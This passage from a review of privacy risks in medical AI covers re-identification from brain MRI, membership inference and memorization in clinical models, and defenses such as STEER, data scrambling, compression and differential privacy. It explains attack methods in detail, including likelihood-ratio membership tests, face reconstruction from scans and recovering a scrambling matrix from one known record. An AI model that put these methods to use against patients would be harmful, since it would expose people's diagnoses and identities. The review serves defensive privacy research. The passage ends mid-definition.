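Heinrich's study is the best evidence that matching can work in a larger group, because it excluded same-day scans and still found the right person among 5,770. However, it compared images, not embeddings, and used sinuses and other structures that skull-stripping removes. Bajar and colleagues describe an attacker whose scans come from another clinic, but they did not test this, since each gallery came from the same dataset as its queries. Sharma and colleagues' results suggest that brain anatomy remains recognizable across scanners, but they too compared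 images directly, so matching might still fail with embeddings.

### From a matched scan to a name

To identify a patient by name, an attacker needs reference images of named people. Social media provides such images of faces. A head MRI usually records the surface of the skin, and software can reconstruct a three-dimensional face from the scan. Radiology Today's *Mayo Clinic Studies Patient Privacy in MRI Research* reports an early demonstration in which Christopher Schwarz and colleagues identified people from brain MRI with commercial face-recognition software.

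*An expert consensus on identification likelihood in NeuroImaging data* (Pernet, Arvaneh and colleagues, 2026) describes a later experiment with 182 people, in which free software ranked the correct photograph first for up to 59% of scans and commercial systems did so for 92–98%. Pernet and colleagues point out that every person's photograph was in the pool, which a real attacker could not count on.

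Researchers usually respond by defacing scans, which means deleting or altering the part that shows the face. Defacing tools vary greatly in how well they prevent matching. *Assessment of Defacing Techniques on Medical Images for Radiation Therapy* describes a test in which a face-recognition program compared defaced scans with the originals. On brain MRI, the program distinguished correct pairs from incorrect ones with an AUC of 0.94 after defacing with one tool, but only 0.59 with another.

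Generative models can also reconstruct a face that was deleted from a scan. Vanderbilt University's *Pitfalls of defacing whole head MRI* (2025) reports reconstructions that were significantly closer to the original faces than an average face was. That is a weak test, since a reconstruction can pass it and still be unrecognizable. In *Red Teaming mri_reface*, a similar attack worked poorly against a tool that replaces the face with a synthetic one, because the attacker could not easily tell where the synthetic part began.

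In a large population, few of these attacks would find the right person. Pernet and colleagues cite a study that identified 9.6% of people from defaced scans when there were 157 possible matches, 0.8% when there were 6,500, and 0.03% when there were 865,000. Even the last rate is about 260 times better than guessing. A defaced scan could therefore help an attacker who had already narrowed the search by other means.

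Defacing does little to prevent linkage because it leaves the brain intact. In an earlier study that Bajar and colleagues cite, members of the same team applied four defacing methods and still matched 66–73% of people by features of their brains. This does not contradict the 0.03% figure, which comes from comparing a damaged face with photographs of strangers rather than an intact brain with another scan of the same brain.

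Pernet and colleagues base their consensus on this difference. A panel of brain-imaging researchers rated 34 types of data and classed only one, unaltered MRI and CT (computed tomography) scans of the head, as "identifiable". They classed 20 types, including defaced and skull-stripped scans, as "distinctive", meaning that the data can single a person out but do not easily lead to a name. They did so mainly because no library of named brain scans is widely available. *Open Data Sharing in Clinical Research and Participants Privacy* (Hallaj, Heinke and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction and uses "pseudo-reidentification" for re-identification that doesn't reveal a name.

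The panel's ratings apply less well to hospital data than to research data. The panel assumed a brain with no visible abnormality, but doctors often order a scan because they suspect one, and an unusual tumor or an old skull fracture can make a patient recognizable. The panel also rated the images alone, without the age, sex and diagnosis that usually come with them.

Hospitals hold large collections of named scans, and someone inside a hospital could use a search like Heinrich's to match an unnamed scan to a named one. Pernet and colleagues consider this unlikely because hospitals control and monitor access to their archives, but those controls would not stop someone who had a stolen copy. Even without names, linking a volunteer's scans from two brain studies could expose her if one study released her year of birth and the other her psychiatric history.

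## What trained models reveal about the patients in their training data

A hospital can share a trained model without releasing records, scans or embeddings. An attacker then has no hospital data to match or probe, but the model may retain information about individual patients. It might help the attacker guess a patient's diagnosis or reveal that the hospital used a particular person's record in training.

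### General patterns and memorized records

A model can guess correctly about a training patient without having memorized that patient's record. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with tuberculosis. A model should predict a raised risk of the disease for a 36-year-old with weight loss and a cough, as it would for anyone with those symptoms, including people outside its training data. It has memorized a record if it predicts that risk for a 36-year-old with only high blood pressure and knee pain merely because that person's training record included tuberculosis.

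Researchers measure memorization of a record by comparing models trained with and without it:

memorization = average confidence in the right answer with the record in training − average confidence without it

If the models have learned only general patterns, the difference is close to zero, no matter how accurate the models are. Measuring it properly requires many models, because two models can differ by chance.

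### Six tests on a model of hospital records

Tonekaboni and colleagues tested one model, EHRMamba2, which was trained on MIMIC-IV. The model reads a patient's history as a sequence of codes for diagnoses, drugs, procedures and laboratory results, and generates codes that might come next. The researchers designed six tests in which an attacker can send the model prompts but cannot inspect its inner workings.

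The first test gave the model the opening codes of 3,000 training patients' records and compared the next 100 codes it generated with the real ones. Longer prompts produced closer matches. But the closest matches were short records made up mostly of routine laboratory tests with normal results, from which an attacker would learn little.

In the second test, the researchers looked for stigmatized illnesses, such as HIV, alcohol dependence and schizophrenia. They removed any code directly related to the illness from the prompt, generated many possible futures for each patient, and counted how often the illness appeared. The table gives the AUCs.

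| What the prompt contained | Infectious disease | Substance abuse | Mental illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age only | 0.548 | 0.622 | 0.604 |
| First 10 codes | 0.672 | 0.706 | 0.669 |
| First 20 codes | 0.697 | 0.719 | 0.681 |
| First 50 codes | 0.742 | 0.751 | 0.724 |

Given only a patient's age, the one demographic fact it uses, EHRMamba2 revealed almost nothing. The researchers flagged a case when a sensitive illness appeared in more than 30% of a patient's generated futures, and age alone produced no flags. With 50 codes, they flagged 387 cases, and between 41% and 72% of the flags were correct, depending on the type of illness. They still missed about nine in ten of the patients who had one of these illnesses.

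A longer history also gives a model more to reason from, so the rising AUCs are not evidence of memorization. Tonekaboni and colleagues report no comparable figures for patients outside the training data, which would have helped distinguish memorization from reasoning. Instead, they examined individual cases. In one, the model predicted HIV for a patient with a very low count of CD8 cells, a type of immune cell, and they accepted this as sound reasoning. In another, it predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of futures for a 48-year-old who came to the emergency department with a history of falls. They counted this as a failure because they saw no relevant clue in the prompt, but heavy drinking is a common cause of falls.

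For the third test, they trained probes to detect the same illnesses from the model's embeddings. The AUCs were between 0.50 and 0.57, far below those of Liao and Voldman's probes for chronic illnesses. These low scores are weak evidence that the embeddings hold no information about the illnesses. Half of the 36 reported AUCs are exactly 0.500, as they would be if the probe gave every patient the same score. The model's own predictions from the same 50 codes reached 0.72 or more, so its hidden layers must have contained some of that information. Even a successful probe would not have proved memorization, since probes can also detect illnesses in people the model never saw.

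The fourth test was membership inference. A model should assign slightly higher probabilities to even the rarest codes in a record it was trained on, so the researchers averaged the log-probabilities of the least likely codes in each record. Patients in the training data scored slightly higher than other patients, but the difference was not statistically significant, even though the attacker had up to 1,024 codes from each record.

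The sixth test, on small groups, also showed no clear memorization. The researchers prompted the model with each patient's age and a diagnosis or procedure that appeared only once in the training data. Two prompts raised concern, one containing a diagnosis of sedative dependence and the other a mild manic episode. But those diagnoses already indicate substance abuse and mental illness, so the model could have inferred these conditions without memorizing the patient. For patients aged 85 and over, the AUCs for sensitive illnesses stayed between 0.47 and 0.57, and the researchers flagged no one.

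### Whether changing a patient's age can reveal memorization

The fifth test was meant to show which of the flagged predictions came from memorization. The researchers changed only one personal detail in the prompt and ran the model again. If the model stops predicting the illness after a small change, they conclude that it had memorized the individual. They conclude that it had learned a general pattern if it makes the same prediction for people of similar ages. In their two examples, a patient with hepatitis C and another with alcohol abuse, the predictions held at nearby ages, and the prediction of alcohol abuse became less likely at much older ages.

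Changing the age is a poor way to separate the two explanations. Many illnesses depend on age, so even a model that memorized no one should change its prediction when the age changes. A sudden drop between 48 and 49 would be more suspicious than a gradual decline, but it could still come from a quirk in how the model handles that number. An unchanged prediction is also inconclusive, because a distinctive set of codes could trigger memorized data whatever age the attacker enters. The paper's appendix reverses the main text's rule by treating a prediction that stays the same when the age changes as a sign of memorization.

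Tonekaboni and colleagues checked the test on a toy model they had programmed to always produce the digit 9 after a sequence beginning with 0 and 1. When they changed the first digit, the share of outputs containing a 9 fell from 100% to about 2.5%. The test therefore detects that a prediction depends on a particular detail, but the rule in this case was a general pattern because it applied to every sequence with that beginning.

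### Comparing training patients with other patients

Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues made the missing comparison in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models* (2026). They trained a similar model on 228,508 patients from MIMIC-IV and kept others out of training. They then chose patients with and without depression and prompted the model with the start of each patient's record, cut to the shortest length that no other training patient shared. The table gives the share of generated continuations that included a depression diagnosis.

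| | In the training data | Held out |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with depression | 16.4% | 16.8% |
| Patients without depression | 11.0% | 12.0% |

The model predicted depression somewhat more often for patients who had it, and the difference was about the same for patients it had never seen, so it was inferring from a general pattern. Memorization would have raised the rate for depressed patients in the training data above 16.8%, but the rate was no higher. The test could have missed some memorization, however, because the prompts were short and about a third of the depressed patients received the diagnosis more than 1,000 codes into their records.

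Stibbe and colleagues also trained a version of the model with a random label, A or B, at the end of each record. Nothing in a patient's medical history predicts the label, so a model can recover it only by memorizing it. The AUC for predicting the label was 0.549 for training patients and 0.500 for the others. The model gave the correct label a probability above 75% for only one of the 228,508 training patients, and it gave the wrong label an equally high probability for another. A model deliberately overtrained on 1,000 patients recovered the labels almost perfectly, so the method can detect strong memorization.

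Language models trained on clinical notes can memorize far more about patients. Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, trained a nine-billion-parameter model on 378,035 notes from family practices. They compared training patients with patients outside the training data who were similar in age, sex and number of notes. When the prompt gave only demographics, the model predicted sensitive diagnoses no better for training patients than for the others. When it gave a patient's name, birth date, last visit date, doctor and clinic, the average AUC was 0.22 higher for training patients. Their AUC reached 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV, counting only the generated notes that mentioned the diagnosis.

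These notes still contained their identifiers, and Safe Harbor would have removed most of the details the attacker typed. The experiment therefore shows that a model can connect a name to a diagnosis it has memorized, which a model trained on properly redacted notes could not do. Whether an unusual job or family history could replace the name is untested. Redaction also misses some identifiers, and a model may repeat those. According to *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025), models trained on clinical records reproduced more than 3,000 pieces of protected health information across 10,000 training samples.

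### Scoring the risk for each patient

Most studies of membership inference report one average for all patients. Knolle, Menten and colleagues scored each patient separately in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Nature, 2026). They trained models on each of seven datasets: two of chest X-rays and one each of mammograms, skin photographs, retinal images, electrocardiograms (ECGs) and emergency department records. The models performed ordinary tasks, such as detecting pneumonia or predicting whether a patient would need a hospital bed.

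Suppose an attacker has a woman's chest X-ray and wants to know whether a hospital used it to train a pneumonia model. The attacker first trains reference models on similar X-rays, some with hers included and some without, and notes how confident each one is in her correct diagnosis. The attacker then sends her X-ray to the hospital's model once and compares its confidence with both groups:

likelihood ratio = chance of this confidence if her X-ray was in training / chance of this confidence if it was not

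A ratio well above 1 suggests that the hospital trained the model on her X-ray. Simpler versions of the attack use only reference models trained without the X-ray and estimate the results for models trained with it.

To find out how well this could work on each person, Knolle and colleagues trained 200 models per dataset, each on a random half of the patients. Every patient was therefore in the training data of about 100 models and absent from the other 100. They converted each model's confidence p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and calculated an AUC for each record:

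AUC = Φ((μ₁ − μ₀) / √(σ₁² + σ₀²))

Here μ₁ and σ₁ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-odds for models trained on the record, and μ₀ and σ₀ are those for models trained without it. If the typical confidence is 90% with the record and 70% without it, and both standard deviations are 0.5, the AUC is 0.97. If the confidences are 72% and 70%, with the same standard deviations, the AUC is only 0.55.

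On average, attacks did little better than guessing, but in every dataset they were almost certain to succeed against a few patients. Each patient's score is the highest among that patient's records, so chance raises it somewhat. With 200 models, a record that no model memorized would usually score within about 0.08 of 0.5, so chance might bring someone with 18 mammograms to nearly 0.6, but it cannot explain scores above 0.95.

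Larger models put more patients at risk. On the skin photographs, the share of patients with an AUC of at least 0.95 rose from none with the smallest model to one in ten with the most exposed model. Much of that rise came from larger images, since doubling the width and height of the images given to the same type of model raised the share from one in 1,000 to one in ten. The photographs came from online skin atlases and had no patient identifiers, so each one counted as a separate patient. The trend was similar on one of the large hospital X-ray datasets, but the attack was generally less successful there.

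Patients from small groups were often overrepresented among the most exposed 1% of records. In the emergency department data, patients insured by Medicaid appeared there 126% more often than their share of the dataset would predict, and Black patients 31% more often. Mammograms with findings suspicious for cancer appeared about 13 times as often as expected, although the models were predicting breast density and never received the cancer findings. This is probably because a model can learn about a common type of case from thousands of similar patients but has to learn about an unusual one from the few records that show it.

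In *Membership Inference Attack Susceptibility of Clinical Language Models*, Jagannatha, Rawat and Yu (2021) tested whether attacks could identify the text used to train early language models on clinical notes. Their best attacks on single text samples flagged training samples only about seven percentage points more often than other samples. Leakage was greater in larger models and when attacks used all of a patient's text at once. Patients with rarer combinations of diseases tended to be more exposed.

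### What the attacker needs and what membership reveals

An attacker needs access to the model and the target's data, as well as computers running models based on similar data, according to *Attackers can extract information about individual patients from AI models* (2026), from Moritz Knolle's university, the Technical University of Munich. An attacker who has all this may have little left to learn. Marzyeh Ghassemi, a member of Tonekaboni's team, asks in MIT News' *MIT scientists investigate memorization risk in the age of clinical AI* why anyone who already had a patient's detailed laboratory results would "need to attack a large foundation model for more".

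Knowing that a patient's record was in a model's training data can reveal an illness that the record itself doesn't mention. Knolle and colleagues give the example of a published model that uses routine blood tests to predict whether cancer immunotherapy will work. Anyone who learns that a person's blood test was in that model's training data learns that the person has cancer, even if the test result doesn't show it.

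The attack, as tested, uses the model's confidence in the correct answer, which for the immunotherapy model would be the result of the patient's cancer treatment. The attacker therefore has to know that result. An attacker who didn't know it could try each possible result, but the attack would probably be less accurate.

However, the attacker may not need the whole record. For some emergency patients, the attack still worked well with only age, sex, main complaints and vital signs. For some heart patients, it also worked with only one of the 12 signals in an ECG.

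Knolle and colleagues also attacked two publicly available chest X-ray models using a single ready-made reference model. This attack required no training, could run on an ordinary computer, and achieved AUCs of 0.61 and 0.65. But the training images came from one hospital and the comparison images from another, so the attack may partly have detected which hospital an image came from. They did not report how well this attack worked on individual patients.

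As with the race probe, a high AUC would still produce many false alarms in a large search. Suppose an insurer checks 10,000 applicants, 20 of whom were in a cancer model's training data, and the attack has an AUC of 0.95 for each of them. If the scores are bell-shaped and the cut-off is halfway between the two groups, the attack would flag about 18 of the 20 and about 1,200 other people. The risk is greater for a patient the attacker has already singled out, especially if that patient's AUC is close to 1.

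### Why the two studies reached different results

Tonekaboni and colleagues found no significant sign of membership, while Knolle and colleagues found patients who were almost fully exposed. Both results can be right. If one patient in 1,000 had an AUC of 0.99 and everyone else had 0.5, the average would be 0.5005. Tonekaboni and colleagues compared training patients with other patients as groups, so they could easily have missed a few exposed people, and they recommend testing individuals as well.

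They also had only one model, so they could not tell how its response to a record would have changed without that record in training. This matters most for unusual patients. A model might have 95% confidence on a typical record that was not in its training data, but only 40% on a rare record that was, up from 20% without it. An attacker who applies a cut-off between 40% and 95% to both would wrongly conclude that only the typical record was in the training data. Reference models solve this problem by showing what confidence to expect for each record.

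The attackers in the two studies therefore differ mainly in what they know. Both can only query the model, but Knolle and colleagues' attacker also knows how similar models respond with and without the target's record. Tonekaboni and colleagues' attacker has no such comparison. The models differ too, since EHRMamba2 generates medical histories and Knolle and colleagues' models make diagnoses and other specific predictions. Nobody has applied the patient-by-patient method to EHRMamba2, so the negative result for that model does not rule out that a few patients are highly exposed.

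Testing one model at a time can hide risk. *From Multiplicity to Vulnerability* (2026) describes three models trained on the same skin images for different tasks, including predicting age. Attacks on the age model alone had an AUC close to 0.5, but an attacker who combined the models' outputs learned more about who was in the training data. Hospitals often train several models on the same patients' data.

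### Effects on a patient's later care

Memorization can also affect patients when nobody attacks the model. In *Memorisation bias in medical AI*, Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a model assesses someone whose earlier records were in its training data. For example, a man whose normal ECGs were in the training data might return years later with a heart attack. If the model partly recognizes him, it may rate a heart attack as less likely than it would for someone whose records it was not trained on.

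The researchers split patients' records by date in four large datasets of ECGs, chest X-rays and emergency records. For each dataset, they trained 200 models, each on the earlier records of a random half of the patients. They then compared how models trained with and without a patient's earlier records made predictions on that patient's later records. Including the earlier records significantly changed some predictions in every dataset. When the researchers instead divided the models into two groups at random, they found no significant differences.

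Most of the changes in predictions were small, but a few exceeded 70 percentage points. In one ECG dataset, some changes appeared more than 25 years after the patient's last training record. On emergency records, a random forest's predictions changed significantly for 2.25% of later records, compared with 0.12% for a neural network and 0.04% for logistic regression, a much simpler method.

Training on a patient's past records pulled a model's predictions toward that patient's earlier state of health. The model was more likely to miss some conditions that were new to the patient, and it was more accurate when nothing had changed. The researchers measured these effects only on records where they had already detected memorization, and they had split the data to include more new conditions than usual. They describe the number of missed diagnoses as modest and observed no harm to real patients.

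The finding also matters for privacy because a membership attack might work with a later record that was never in the training data. Knolle and colleagues found the signal such an attack would need but did not test the attack.

A hospital could avoid the diagnostic problem by not using the model on patients whose records trained it, but de-identification makes those patients hard to find. The eICU team, for example, kept no key linking its random patient numbers to the originals. A hospital that kept such a key could protect returning patients from these errors, but anyone who obtained the key would learn who was in the training data without attacking the model.

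## Removing sensitive attributes from learned representations

A hospital that wants to share a model's representations could retrain the model to remove each patient's sex, age or race from them. Ideally, the new representations would still show which patients are likely to get worse, but a probe trained on them would predict the removed attribute no better than guessing.

Researchers also try to remove sensitive attributes to make models fairer, which is a different goal from protecting privacy. Liao's 2024 doctoral thesis, *Machine Learning for Sepsis Prognosis*, describes a strategy for making clinical predictions "minimally based on patient-sensitive information". Even if a model's predictions ignore a patient's sex, someone might still infer it from the model's hidden layers.

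### Why the attribute is hard to separate from the illness

The SOFA score adds points for high creatinine and uses the same thresholds for men and women. A man with a level of 1.2 milligrams per deciliter gets a point, while a woman with a level of 1.0 gets none, although both are near the top of the normal range for their sex. A model could hide the patient's sex by recording only how unusual the level is for that sex, but it would then lose the actual level, which it needs to predict the score.

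The conflict arises whenever an attribute is correlated with the outcome or with the measurements that predict it. Samuelson (2026), in *Informationally Compressive Anonymization*, points out that a representation may then reveal the attribute even if nobody could reconstruct the patient's record from it. If a representation Z predicts an outcome Y perfectly, it must contain at least as much information about the attribute A as the outcome does:

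I(A; Z) ≥ I(A; Y)

This minimum can be small. Suppose 16% of patients aged 67 or over die in hospital, compared with 8% of younger patients. Someone who knew only which patients had died could predict their age group with an AUC of just 0.54. Real models produce a graded risk, which can reveal more about age than the outcome itself. Even so, Liao and Voldman predicted age from their mortality transformer with an AUC of 0.869, which is probably far more than the task requires. A hospital should therefore be able to remove some of the age information with little loss of clinical value.

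### How STEER divides a representation

Liao and Voldman designed STEER, a variational autoencoder, to put sensitive information in a separate part of the representation that a hospital can discard. An autoencoder has an encoder, which compresses data into a short list of numbers, and a decoder, which is trained to rebuild the data from that list. In a variational autoencoder, the encoder produces a range of likely values for each number and draws one at random.

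STEER's encoder receives 108 variables for each hour of a patient's stay and produces an output with two parts. The sensitive part, b, has one number per hour for each attribute the hospital wants to isolate. The non-sensitive part, z, holds the rest. The decoder uses both parts to rebuild the series, while one small network predicts the attribute from b alone and another predicts the SOFA score from z alone. After training, the hospital can discard b or replace it with noise, as Liao and Voldman suggested in their 2023 preprint.

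Training adjusts the networks to maximize this function:

L = (β/T) × {E[log p(X|z,b)] − D[q(z,b|X) ‖ p(z,b)]} + α × E[log p(A|b)] − γ × D[q(z,b) ‖ q(z)∏q(bⱼ)] − θ × (clinical error)

X is the patient's series, T is its length in hours, and E is an average. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. The Greek letters are weights the researchers choose.

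| Term | Weight | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | β = 0.0001 | Rebuilding the series accurately from z and b, while keeping the encoder's output close to a standard bell curve |
| Attribute prediction | α = 0.5 to 5 | Putting enough information in b to predict sex, age or race |
| Independence | γ = 0.5 | Making b and z unrelated, so that neither helps to predict the other |
| Clinical task | θ = 1 to 10 | Predicting the SOFA score accurately from z |

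The independence term is the hardest to compute because the joint distribution of z and b across all patients is unknown. STEER estimates the term with an adversary, a network trained to distinguish real pairs of z and b from artificial ones. In the usual version of this technique, each artificial pair combines one patient's z with another patient's b. If z and b are independent, the adversary can do no better than chance. When it does better, its confidence gives an estimate of how strongly z and b depend on each other, and training changes the encoder to reduce that dependence.

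Liao and Voldman took the independence and attribute terms from FactorVAE and Flexibly Fair VAE, adapted them to time series, and trained everything in a single stage. They also divided the reconstruction term by T to allow for stays of different lengths, which improved both the attribute and clinical predictions.

The reconstruction term is a drawback for privacy because it trains the encoder to keep any detail that helps rebuild the series, even if the clinical task doesn't need it. Samuelson recommends setting the equivalent weight to zero in his own system, because an encoding meant to protect privacy should not support reconstruction.

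### What the separation costs

Liao and Voldman judged STEER by how well b predicts the attribute and how well z predicts the SOFA score. Without STEER, the typical SOFA error was 1.69 points. The table gives their results when they isolated one attribute at a time, with θ set to 5 and the reconstruction term divided by T.

| Attribute | AUC from the raw series | AUC from b | SOFA error from z |
|---|---|---|---|
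| Sex | 0.857 | 0.817 | 1.75 |
| Age | 0.876 | 0.841 | 1.73 |
| Race | 0.833 | 0.755 | 1.76 |

The paper summarizes this as keeping 90.6% to 96.0% of the original AUC while raising the error by 2.4% to 4.1%. The AUC percentages overstate how much b preserved, because a useless b would score 0.5, which is about 60% of the original. If AUC is measured from 0.5 instead, b kept 89% of the signal for sex, 91% for age and 77% for race.

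Changing the weights shifted the balance, though not always steadily. When the researchers raised θ from 1 to 5 to 10 without dividing by T, the SOFA error in the model for sex fell from 1.91 to 1.78 to 1.73, and the AUC from b fell from 0.828 to 0.806. In the model for age, the error fell from 1.91 to 1.74 and then rose to 1.87, so a hospital could not rely on raising one weight to improve clinical predictions.

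Isolating all three attributes at once was much more expensive.

| α | AUC for sex | AUC for age | AUC for race | SOFA error from z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.752 | 0.764 | 0.747 | 1.90 |
| 2 | 0.775 | 0.806 | 0.769 | 2.09 |
| 5 | 0.761 | 0.804 | 0.775 | 2.91 |

The lowest of these errors is 12% above the original, and the highest is 72% above it. Raising α from 2 to 5 added 0.82 points of error and hardly changed the AUCs. Hospitals would usually want to hide several attributes together, so these results are more relevant to them than the single-attribute results.

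### How much could remain in z

A hospital that discards b and releases z needs to know how well an attacker could predict the attribute from z. In their main results, Liao and Voldman report the AUC for predicting it from b. That AUC could be high even if STEER offered no protection, because the encoder could store the patient's sex in both b and z.

The independence term is supposed to prevent this. If it worked perfectly, b's AUC would be useful evidence after all, because of a rule about independent quantities:

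I(A; b) + I(A; z) ≤ I(A; X)

Both parts, z and b, come from the series X, so together they cannot contain more information about the patient's sex than X does. If they are independent, neither repeats what the other contains, so together they contain at least the sum of what each contains alone. Therefore, the more information b contains about the patient's sex, the less z can contain.

The limit is fairly loose for the AUCs that STEER achieved. For sex, the AUC was 0.857 from the raw series and 0.817 from b. If the scores follow bell curves, as in the earlier calculation for race, z could predict sex with an AUC of up to about 0.68. When STEER isolated three attributes with α at 0.5, the AUC for sex from b was only 0.752, so the AUC from z could be as high as about 0.77.

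The true figure could be lower, because STEER's random draws and compression may destroy some of the information. It could also be higher, because the 0.857 is one control model's result and the series may contain more information than that model extracted. The independence term also only discourages dependence between b and z. Liao and Voldman's main results do not include how much dependence remained, and the adversary that estimates it could miss some. Training a new probe on z would measure this much more directly.

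The preprint on STEER described its representations as easy to modify to "eliminate" the influence of sensitive information. The 2024 journal version changed "eliminate" to "mitigate", which is weaker and fits the evidence better.

STEER also does not remove information about the 15 chronic illnesses. Part z must still predict the SOFA score, so it probably reveals kidney and liver disease, which many patients would want to hide more than their sex. Hiding sex would not necessarily prevent linkage either, since the brain MRI encoder that revealed the least about sex was also the easiest to match.

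### Adversarial training and concept erasure

A more direct approach is to train an adversary to predict the attribute from the representation itself. The encoder and the clinical model then minimize:

clinical error − λ × adversary's error

Meanwhile, the adversary is trained to minimize its own error. If it learns to detect sex from hemoglobin, the encoder's training reduces the information about hemoglobin in the representation, and the adversary has to rely on other information. A larger weight λ hides the attribute better but generally makes the clinical predictions worse. Edwards and Storkey's *Censoring Representations with an Adversary* (2016), which Liao and Voldman cite, is an early example of this approach.

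Even if the adversary does no better than guessing when training ends, the representation may still reveal the sensitive attribute, because the encoder was trained against that particular network. A real attacker works with a fixed encoder and can choose a larger network, train it for longer and collect data from more labeled patients. The adversary may also have failed because the encoder kept changing too fast for it to learn.

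Concept erasure edits the encoder's finished representations instead of retraining it. In a simple version, the hospital averages the embeddings of its female patients and those of its male patients, then removes the direction in which the two averages differ from every embedding. A linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the numbers in an embedding, then gives the same average result for both groups.

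A nonlinear probe might still recover an attribute that linear probes cannot. Suppose each embedding has two numbers, women's embeddings are equally often (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and men's are equally often (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The average is (0, 0) for both sexes, and every linear probe has an AUC of 0.5. But a probe that multiplies the two numbers gets 1 for every woman and −1 for every man, so it always identifies sex correctly.

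A probe's score is a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. A high score proves a leak, but a low one may reflect a poor probe, as with Ji and colleagues' LSTM probes. A convincing test of a defense would first try several kinds of probe on the original data, then train each kind on the output of the frozen encoder.

### Scrambling the measurements before training

Thakur and colleagues tried to prevent leaks by changing the data instead of the model's training goal. They divided each variable in a patient's series into blocks of four consecutive values and scrambled each block with one of two methods. Random projection multiplies the block by a secret 4 × 4 matrix of random numbers. Random quantum encoding uses the four values to set the states of four qubits, passes the qubits through a circuit with random settings, and measures the result.

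They trained five kinds of neural network on original and scrambled data from MIMIC-III, eICU and PhysioNet 2012, a public set of 8,000 intensive-care stays. The models predicted death in hospital, except on eICU, where they predicted acute respiratory failure. A single linear layer was then used to predict the patient's sex from each model's last hidden layer. The table shows how far average performance fell, as a percentage of performance on the original data.

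| Dataset and encoding | Clinical task | Predicting sex |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III, quantum | 3.5% | 20.1% |
| MIMIC-III, random projection | 15.3% | 23.5% |
| PhysioNet, quantum | 5.1% | 22.7% |
| PhysioNet, random projection | 22.4% | 28.2% |
| eICU, quantum | 2.1% | 23.1% |
| eICU, random projection | 12.5% | 31.1% |

If the probe's AUC for sex was 0.80 on the original data, a 20% drop would leave it at 0.64, so some information about sex would still leak. For the 25 disorders in MIMIC-III, the reported drops would take the average AUC from about 0.7 to about 0.61 with quantum encoding and 0.57 with random projection. On eICU, the researchers also tried to predict whether patients were African-American, Asian, Caucasian or Hispanic. They report that scrambling made these predictions less accurate, but they plot the results without stating the size of the drop.

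Quantum encoding looks like the better option, since it reduced the leak by a similar amount with a much smaller loss of clinical accuracy. But the probe was linear, so the results do not show whether scrambling removed the information or only made it harder to extract.

Random projection, at least, keeps all the information in the original data, because a random 4 × 4 matrix can almost always be inverted, and someone who has the matrix can recover the original values exactly. A sufficiently powerful network could in principle learn to compensate for the matrix without seeing it. The models' worse clinical predictions suggest that they learned less from the scrambled data about both the patients' illness and their sex.

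Thakur and colleagues attribute the smaller leak to the information bottleneck principle, the idea that a good representation keeps only what the task needs. They estimated that the hidden layers shared less information with the inputs when the data were scrambled, but a model that had learned less about everything would show the same pattern. The published version, *Data encoding for healthcare data democratization and information leakage prevention*, concludes more cautiously that scrambling could "potentially" make models less susceptible to leaks.

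Anyone with one original record and its scrambled version could also work out the matrix, as Thakur and colleagues concede. A 48-hour series for one variable has 12 blocks of four values, and four linearly independent blocks determine all 16 numbers in the matrix. A former patient with a copy of her own chart could do this if she could identify her scrambled record, and she could then unscramble everyone else's. Thakur and colleagues argue that the quantum version is harder to reverse, because different quantum states can produce the same measurement.

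They also propose that hospitals pool scrambled data to train shared models. The hospitals would first have to agree on the same transformation, since a model could not easily learn from data scrambled in different ways. Each hospital would then know the secret settings used to scramble the others' data and, with random projection, could recover the original measurements.

### Compressing records for one task

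Samuelson, an executive at Integrated Quantum Technologies, proposes VEIL, a system that compresses each record into a few numbers chosen for a single prediction task. The hospital keeps the encoder and releases only the compressed records. When the task is classification, training pulls the encodings of each class together, which removes many of the differences between individuals.

Samuelson argues mathematically that nobody can reconstruct the original records from these encodings. Even if this is true, an attacker could still infer patients' attributes. For example, an encoding that reduced every record to "female" or "male" would be impossible to reverse but would still reveal every patient's sex.

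He therefore tested attribute inference separately, on eight datasets. His attacker has the encoded records, the true attribute for some of the same people, and a way to match the two, such as a shared identifier, a timestamp or the order of the rows. The attacker trains a classifier on the matched records and applies it to the others. On two datasets, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the attack did significantly better than a baseline that ignored the encodings. For MNIST's images of handwritten digits, the attribute was whether the digit is odd, and for Fashion-MNIST's images of clothing, it was whether the garment is for the upper body. The leak was unavoidable because both attributes follow from the class that the encoding was designed to preserve.

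Only one of the eight datasets was medical, a collection of mammograms, and the attack on it failed. The attribute was whether the image belonged to the set showing a mass, not the patient's age or race, so the result is weak evidence of whether compression would hide demographics in hospital records.

The successes may also understate the leak, because Samuelson measured the attack by its gain in accuracy. Accuracy can hide much of what a classifier has learned about a rare attribute, as it did with the race probe. On Home Credit, a lending dataset, the gain was exactly zero, as it would be if the classifier gave everyone the more common answer. An AUC could have shown whether the classifier's scores still contained a signal.

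An attacker needs matched labels only if the hospital keeps the encoder private. Anyone who could run the encoder could use it on MIMIC-IV patients, whose sex and race are recorded, and train a probe on the results without any leaked labels. The probe might then work on another hospital's encoded records, as Liao and Voldman's probes did when transferred from MIMIC-IV to eICU. VEIL blocks this attack by rejecting arbitrary requests to the encoder, and Samuelson advises against storing or exporting encoded records in any form that someone could link to outside data.

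## Differential privacy, synthetic records and tests before release

Removing sex or race from a representation does little to hide whose records trained a model. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) trained classifiers on embeddings of chest X-rays, then erased the sex, race and age information that a linear probe could detect and retrained the classifiers. Membership inference attacks worked just as well. Patients whose embeddings strongly revealed these attributes were no more vulnerable to the attacks than other patients. A hospital worried about membership inference needs another defense, and the main candidate is differential privacy.

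### The definition and the noise

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the output of a computation. Suppose a hospital trains a model with a procedure that involves some randomness, so the same records can produce slightly different models. Let S be the full dataset and S′ the same dataset without one woman's data. The procedure M is differentially private if, for any such woman and every set E of possible models:

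Pr[M(S) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(S′) ∈ E] + δ

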